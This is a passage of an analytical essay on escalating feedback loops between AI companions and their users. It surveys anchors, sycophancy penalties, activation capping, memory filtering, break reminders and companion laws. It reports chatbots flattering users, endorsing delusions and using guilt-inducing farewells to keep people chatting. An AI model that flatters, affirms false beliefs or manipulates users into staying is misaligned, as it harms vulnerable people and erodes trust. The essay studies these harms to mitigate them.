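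Brandt's other rules don't make this loop stable either. The cap has no effect while changes are smaller than κ, and once they are larger, the companion can still rise by κ every turn. The dead band stops small disturbances but can make larger ones permanent. With ε = 0.1, a user who starts 0.05 above normal returns to normal, while one who starts at 0.2 pulls the companion up to 0.2, where it stays, and the user settles at 0.25. The maximum radius does end the growth, with the companion at ρ and this user at 1.25ρ, but whether that is safe depends on what the companion says at ρ.

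An anchor that pulls all the time, and not only at the edge, does change the condition. If the companion also loses a share γ of its distance from its ordinary level each turn, the rule becomes

m(next) = (1−α−γ)·m + α·u.

This lowers the carry-over without raising the gain, and the loop settles if

(1−a)(α+γ) > b·α.

With a = 0.8, b = 0.25 and α = 0.2, the pull γ must exceed 0.05. At γ = 0.1, the disturbance that doubled every 30 turns instead halves about every 33. Smoothing now helps too, because a companion that adapts more slowly needs a weaker pull. If it adapted faster, at α = 0.5, γ would have to exceed 0.125.

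With this limit, the companion no longer adapts fully to its user. When the user changes lastingly, the companion changes by only α/(α+γ) as much. To prevent a runaway loop, that share has to stay below 80% for this user and below 50% for a more suggestible user with b = 0.4. A company that uses one setting for everyone must therefore either adapt less than it safely could to most users or leave the most suggestible ones unprotected.

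The anchor must also stay fixed. If the company keeps recalculating the companion's "normal" personality from its recent conversations, the anchor gradually follows the drift. The companion then matches its user completely in the long run, and the condition goes back to 1−a > b.

### Reminders and reference models

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring such a pull in conversations. The study compared three models' word-by-word predictions with those of GPT-4.1, a fixed reference, in simulated retail and airline conversations where the models played customers. The gap between the predictions stayed within a narrow range even without reminders. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average gap by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's rating of how well they kept to their role and goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

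Reminders had mixed results in a writing task where the instructions increasingly conflicted. They lowered the estimated level at which the gap settled from 20.4 to 17.6 for a small Llama model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for a larger one. A large gap on one turn didn't lead to a large gap on the next, so reminders had no build-up to stop. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles and that reminders can control it, but eight turns of rewriting a passage are a poor guide to months with a companion.

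In their model, a reminder subtracts a fixed amount from the gap. In the two-variable model, that would lower the level at which a stable loop settles but would not change the stability condition. In an unstable loop, it would hold back only small rises, as goodwill did in Richardson's model of an arms race. A reminder would act as an anchor only if it removed a share of the rise, so that it took more off larger rises.

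Developers already use a kind of anchor when they train a model on ratings. Like COPE, the training penalizes the model for moving far from its original version. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this penalty doesn't by itself keep sycophancy from rising. In the ideal case, training produces replies in these proportions:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β·reward)

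A smaller β keeps the trained model closer to the original. Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user. Training would raise agreement to 54% at β = 1, but only to 32% at β = 0.1. Lowering β makes the increase smaller, but agreeing still earns more than correcting the user.

Shapira and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level. In this example, that penalty is one point. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, which changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

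The correction would lower d, but the original model may already be too agreeable. Developers also have to know which beliefs are false, because sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief. That is easier to judge for a medical claim than for a belief that a colleague's silence was an insult. Requiring the companion to say only true things is no substitute, because it can still select the truths that suit the user, as Chandra and colleagues found.

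### Holding the persona in place inside the network

Even a well-trained model can change character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, a project involving Anthropic researchers, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. They had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the activations for the model's normal behaviour, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position on it indicates how close the model is to its default persona, a helpful AI assistant.

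They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the default persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether the AI was conscious. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. In the two-variable model, this suggests a high gain and little carry-over from the AI's own previous position, although the user's message also reflects everything said before it.

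To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. If h is the model's list of internal numbers at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis and h·v is the model's position along it, the software changes the numbers to

h(new) = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0).

If the position is below the threshold τ, the software moves it up to τ; otherwise, it leaves the position unchanged. This works like Brandt's maximum radius, but in one direction only. The threshold that worked best was close to the model's average position when it behaved normally.

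Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to draw out harmful answers. Performance didn't fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence.

Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations closer to those of AI companions. In one, a user who believed they had discovered something about AI consciousness mentioned that their family was worried, and Qwen 3 32B called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, the user withdrew from other people and Qwen promised to be with them forever. With capping, Qwen responded cautiously to the first user and gently encouraged the second to seek out other people. But the replays reused the same user messages, so they don't show how a real user would have reacted to the capped responses.

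Capping may remove some of a companion's character. Users often choose a companion because it plays a pirate or a devoted girlfriend, and both roles are far from a helpful assistant. In one replay, the capped model still accepted a role as an insider trader but redirected requests for illegal help. The emotional intelligence test is reassuring about the model's skill, but it didn't measure whether users felt cared for.

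The method also depends on a good default persona. If a model flatters everyone by default, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update, keeping it close to that default would preserve the flattery. Lu and colleagues tested only openly available models, none of them among the most advanced, and used simulated users.

### Forgetting without losing what is useful

Filtering or deleting stored memories lowers c. In the first worked example, where a = 0.8 and both gains are 0.2, the loop settles if c is below 0.8. The company therefore doesn't have to erase everything, and could keep the name of a user's sister but delete last month's verdict on the user's theory.

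*Recalling Too Well* compares several ways of changing what memory contains, but not deletion by age. In its simulated chats, a user expresses a mistaken belief, and the memory system Mem0 stores notes about the conversation. A model then answers a related question in a new chat. Sycophancy is the share of questions that the model got right without history but now answers in line with the user's mistake. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test of remembering long conversations.

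| What the memory supplies | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science questions | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's usual notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| The same notes, with a warning that they may be wrong | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also cover the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| A written summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries reduced sycophancy the most and slightly improved recall, so a safer memory need not be less useful. But on the moral questions, they still led to about twice as much sycophancy as giving the model the original conversation. The test chats had at most four messages from each side, and summaries would probably get worse over months, since this version had no way to reconcile new information with old.

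When the software processed the assistant's replies, it often recorded a user's mistake and the assistant's correction as conflicting beliefs held by the user. A companion using these notes might tell someone that they had doubts they never expressed.

Removing only the harmful notes looks difficult. In *Recalling Too Well*, small models trained to predict which memories would turn a right answer into a wrong one were mostly unreliable. Having users retract their own statements worked much better, though someone in a runaway loop is unlikely to do so. When the user accepted the assistant's correction, sycophancy on moral questions under Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

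Filtering can also remove a good influence. When the model was initially wrong and the user's stored belief was right, memory led the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of the moral cases.

### Penalizing changes in the user

All these brakes act on the companion's behaviour. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to limit the effect on the user, which corresponds to b. Their recommender learns from past choices how people's preferences change, then uses that model to predict the effect of different recommendations. It gets a score that adds up three things: how much the user would enjoy an item

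- with their current preferences,
- with the preferences they started with, and
- with the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

A recommender that makes someone love one type of video does well on the first part but badly on the other two. Carroll and colleagues treat the person's starting preferences and the preferences that random recommendations would produce as "safe" comparisons, without assuming that either is ideal.

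In a simulation, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. Users' preferences also stayed closer to the safe comparisons. The combined score improved even when the recommender trained on a learned model of users instead of the true one. However, the researchers designed the simulated users so that changing their preferences would increase engagement, and real people may be harder to predict.

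A penalty based on predicted changes in a user's beliefs would often punish a companion's harmless replies and miss harmful ones, because language models predict these changes poorly. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested such predictions for conversations with a potentially manipulative AI. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was only about 0.3 to 0.5, so the predictions accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. They were also systematically wrong about the size of the changes.

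It is also unclear what safe baseline a companion should be compared with. A random recommender is easy to build, but a companion that replied at random would be useless. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talk to a model with people who read static cards on the same topic. The cards could serve as a baseline for effects on beliefs, but they would work less well for affection because people seldom become attached to static text.

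Some users want to change. A shy person may use a companion to become more confident, and a penalty on any departure from their starting point would also penalize that progress. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes. A companion could ask users which changes they want, but the loop may already have altered what they want.

### Recovering after a bad reply

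No limit will prevent every bad reply, and one applied late may not reverse the escalation unless it lasts long enough. In the earlier example with two resting states, suppose the user and the companion are both at an intensity of 4, and the company wipes the companion's memory, which drops its intensity to 0. The user is still at 4, which drives the companion's intensity back up, and both return to 4. If the companion instead stays calm for two more turns before it starts reacting to the user again, the user falls to 2.56 and both return to normal.

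The chatbots in the 19 delusional chat logs were influenced most by their own earlier messages. Mehta and colleagues therefore argue that tests should check both whether a chatbot avoids harmful replies and whether it can recover after giving one. They recommend basing these tests on real delusional conversations.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes several ways to test whether a model recovers after a user has pressed a false claim. One keeps the conversation and tells the model to check the facts itself. Another keeps the conversation but adds trusted evidence, and a third gives the model a new statement of the question that leaves out the user's unsupported claims. A company could use the same comparison to find out whether a companion needs better evidence or a clean start. The paper's questions are multiple-choice, though, and there is no answer key for a question such as whether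 a companion loves its user.

Another option is to remove the companion's earlier replies from the text it reads. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models relied too heavily on their past replies in roughly 14% of turns in a sample of real conversations. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how an early misreading can keep affecting a model's replies after the user has given it enough information to correct the mistake. It cites evidence that leaving out the assistant's messages recovers much of the lost accuracy.

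Memory became less sycophantic when it included the assistant's replies, but this effect probably depends on what the replies contained. In *Recalling Too Well*, one memory system that retained the assistant's position had a sycophancy rate on moral questions of 24.8% when the assistant had been supportive and 15.7% when it had been critical. Keeping the replies therefore helps if the companion has disagreed with the user but hurts if it has been flattering them. Dropping all the replies would also make a companion forget its promises and lose track of a shared story.

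*Mutable Transcripts* (2026) lets users edit the conversation history that the model reads. This gives users more choice than automatic deletion does, and it would help someone who notices that a conversation has gone wrong. But a user who believes the companion's praise has no reason to delete it.

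## Do breaks, warnings and legal rules work as brakes?

Unlike limits on adaptation, breaks, notices and session limits interrupt the conversation without changing the companion itself. Lawmakers have mostly chosen these measures, probably because a regulator can more easily check whether a reminder appeared than how strongly a model echoes its user.

### What a pause does to each side

During a pause, the user's excitement usually fades, but the companion doesn't change, because a language model computes nothing between messages. In the 19 chat logs involving delusions, each message's influence halved within three turns, so a new chat without memory should start almost free of it. But reopening the old chat, or using stored memory in a new one, can restore the earlier state.

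The table illustrates this with the runaway pair from the worked example (a = 0.8, b = 0.2, c = 0.85 and d = 0.2), and assumes they talk once a day. It also assumes that a night's sleep halves the user's intensity, and that sleep plus an evening with sceptical friends cuts it to a fifth. Both figures are invented. The last column shows the longest daily session that still leaves the pair calmer from one day to the next.

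| Between sessions | User's intensity left | Companion's intensity left | Longest safe session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, memory kept | 50% | 100% | 9 turns |
| Sleep and friends, memory kept | 20% | 100% | 16 turns |
| Sleep, memory cleared | 50% | 0% | 57 turns |
| Sleep and friends, memory cleared | 20% | 0% | 92 turns |

With its memory intact, the companion excites the user again within a few turns, so the night has little effect. Clearing the memory helps more than seeing friends does in this example, but the model leaves out that friends can reduce the user's trust in the companion, which lowers the gain b permanently. Deleting a chat can't do that, and a user who still believes the theory can type it in again.

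When there are two resting states, a single pause can end the escalation if it takes the pair below the tipping point. In the earlier example, with both sides at 4, the user would have to fall below 1 overnight if the companion kept its memory, but only below 3 if the company cleared that memory.

### Reminders, limits and goodbyes

A reminder works as a brake only if the user acts on it. Direct evidence on companion users is thin, and research on other digital products gives mixed results. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that a tool that let people set their own daily limits on phone apps reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. Other participants were paid to use the apps less, and they continued to do so after the payments ended. That suggests a long enough break can weaken a habit, which would lower the user's carry-over.

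Compulsory limits look less promising. In a 2023 paper, Zendle and colleagues examined billions of hours of video game play from before and after China restricted minors' playing time in 2019. They found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. The data didn't show players' ages, so a drop among minors could have gone unnoticed, but minors may also have evaded the restriction by borrowing adults' accounts. Users of AI companions could get round a limit even more easily by opening a different chatbot.

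Notices that the companion is an AI address a mistake that few users make. People who fall in love with Replika or ChatGPT generally know that it's software. Allan Brooks knew it too, but ChatGPT's assurance that his mathematics was sound misled him. A notice that the chatbot may be flattering the user would address the problem more directly, though in the simulations such a warning reduced false certainty but didn't eliminate it. A "not human" notice could also hurt someone who turned to a companion because nobody else was available.

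Control over memory would let users make their own pauses more effective, but many want to preserve their companions instead. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on a Reddit forum, a survey and interviews to examine how people maintain and recover their companions. After several Chinese services closed in July 2026, some users tried to revive their partners by uploading their chat histories to other apps, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

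The companion may also discourage users from taking a break. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps gave manipulative replies to more than a third of the farewells it examined, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies kept people chatting for longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that measured only session length would misjudge the tactic.

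### What the laws require

The table covers the main rules in force in early December 2026. The American rows come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) and *Section 1701* (2025). The Chinese row follows the complete Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and the European row describes two articles of the EU's AI Act.

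| Law | In force since | Main requirements | Part of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | A notice that the companion isn't human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours; a protocol for suicidal users | User's gain, at most |
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human; for everyone, a notice if they could reasonably be misled, and a suicide protocol | Pauses for minors; user's gain, at most |
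| China's interim measures | July 15, 2026 | A reminder every two hours; no excessive flattery that causes dependence and damages relationships; easy exit; an option to delete chats; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Pauses, and the companion's gain and carry-over |
| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | February 2, 2025 (bans); August 2, 2026 (disclosure) | No manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm; a notice that the user is dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious | The companion's push on the user; user's gain, at most |

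SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its "adaptive, human-like responses" and its ability to sustain a relationship over many interactions, but it limits neither. An adult in Brooks's position would get no break reminder under California's law, and under New York's he would get a reminder every three hours that ChatGPT isn't human. Both states' suicide protocols could save lives, but they take effect only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. A user in a runaway loop may do so late or never.

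China's measures come closest to regulating the loop. Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce dependence. They must let users leave when they ask, without prolonging the conversation, which would rule out many of the farewell tactics. The full text of the measures applies the two-hour reminder to all continuous use, although the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links it to signs of dependence.

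Some of these provisions will be hard to apply. China's ban on flattery applies only if the flattery also leads to dependence and damages real relationships, so it might not cover a companion that endorsed a user's delusion without making the user dependent. Users can delete chat records and other interaction data, but it's unclear whether this includes the notes a companion has written about them. If those notes survived, they could bring back the earlier state. The EU's ban on manipulation is easier to apply to a companion that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave than to a companion and user who gradually encourage each other without anyone having planned it.

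California has already gone further for minors with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law will impose time limits on minors' use of chatbots and require operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm. It also amends SB 243's section on reminders (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January at the earliest, so the older reminder rule presumably still applied in early December.

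### Who enforces the rules

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. So far, though, the most prominent American cases rest on other laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 under laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging that it falsely marketed ChatGPT as safe. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a 67-page complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, all within 14 months.

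Lawsuits and bad publicity can also lead companies to adopt limits voluntarily, but those limits may not last. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports a warning from state attorneys general that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's restrictions on minors. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company's chief executive says the new owner is committed to upholding its safety standards. China's measures would generally require a provider to get users' explicit consent before giving their chats to another company.

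Chinese fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. But the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, and providers need a safety assessment before launching one. The large companies acted before they knew how strict the authorities would be. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, the chatbots of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, suspended their AI agent features around the time the measures took effect. As a result, a law that required reminders and easier exits ended many users' relationships with their companions.

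### When the brake is abrupt

Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, told the Associated Press that she cried for days after losing him without getting to say goodbye. China's measures require providers to give notice before closing a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they can't, but notice alone doesn't give users a way to end the relationship.

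The best evidence on such losses comes from a study by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, which Boles describes. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates. The first came in February 2023, when Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The second came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which users found colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

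Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Many users said their companion was "gone" or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These figures count posts rather than people, and someone who is upset may post more often. Reddit users are also more likely than others to be heavy users, and the researchers had no clinical assessments. Still, a sudden rise after two separate updates is hard to explain without the updates. The GPT-5 case matters most here because lowering the companion gain would require less sycophancy, and users can feel rejected by such a change even when it makes the loop safer.

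The reaction may have been milder on the ChatGPT forum because OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change came without warning. But Replika is sold for intimate relationships and ChatGPT isn't, which could explain the difference equally well. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, many users found it abrupt despite the notice, according to *Abrupt Termination* (inbetweenminds, a clinician's blog).

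Giving users a choice may not prevent grief either. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports on a small study of posts about GPT-4o's replacement. Posts that described the change as forced were more likely to include demands for rights and fair treatment, but no more likely to include expressions of grief or attachment. An option to keep the old model would probably have made users less angry, but it would have prevented grief only by keeping the old companion and its sycophancy.

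Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, expect such endings to become more common as regulations increase, and found no platform that had deliberately designed one. In the communities they studied, people's reactions depended partly on how final the loss seemed and how human they considered the companion. A companion that had presented itself as a person for months would therefore be harder to shut down safely, which is a reason to limit such claims from the start.

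### Protection or freedom to choose?

The strongest argument for protection is that people in a runaway loop are unlikely to notice it. The loop also changes their judgment of the companion, so their consent in the tenth week may only be a result of the previous nine. Friends can't see the conversation, and the company profits when it continues. Children have the weakest defences. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and didn't want to talk to real people. Xinhua is a state news agency defending a state policy, and the survey doesn't show that AI caused this preference. Still, a child who feels this way could lose years of practice at friendship.

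Those who put autonomy first can point out that most measured loops settle, and that adults are entitled to relationships others find foolish. Some of these relationships help. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that AI supported her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. De Freitas himself says that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, the columnist Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should also support people looking for comfort, because a ban leaves their need unmet. Some Chinese users suspect that the government wants women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children. No direct evidence supports this suspicion, but a state that decides which attachments are healthy can abuse that power.

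The two sides disagree less about some brakes than others. An easy exit, honest replies and the ability to delete memories take nothing from a user who is happy with a companion. Banning virtual partners for children is also easier to defend than banning them for adults, since the law already limits children's choices in many areas. Shutting down an adult service is the hardest to justify on current evidence, because it imposes a definite loss on many people to stop escalation loops when nobody knows how common they are.

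A loop can sometimes be stopped without ending the relationship. In the runaway example, the loop settles once the companion's gain falls from 0.2 to below 0.15. The company would only have to make the companion just over a quarter less responsive, and it could do this over several weeks while telling users why. Escalation would continue during the early weeks, so someone in immediate danger would need faster help, preferably from a person.
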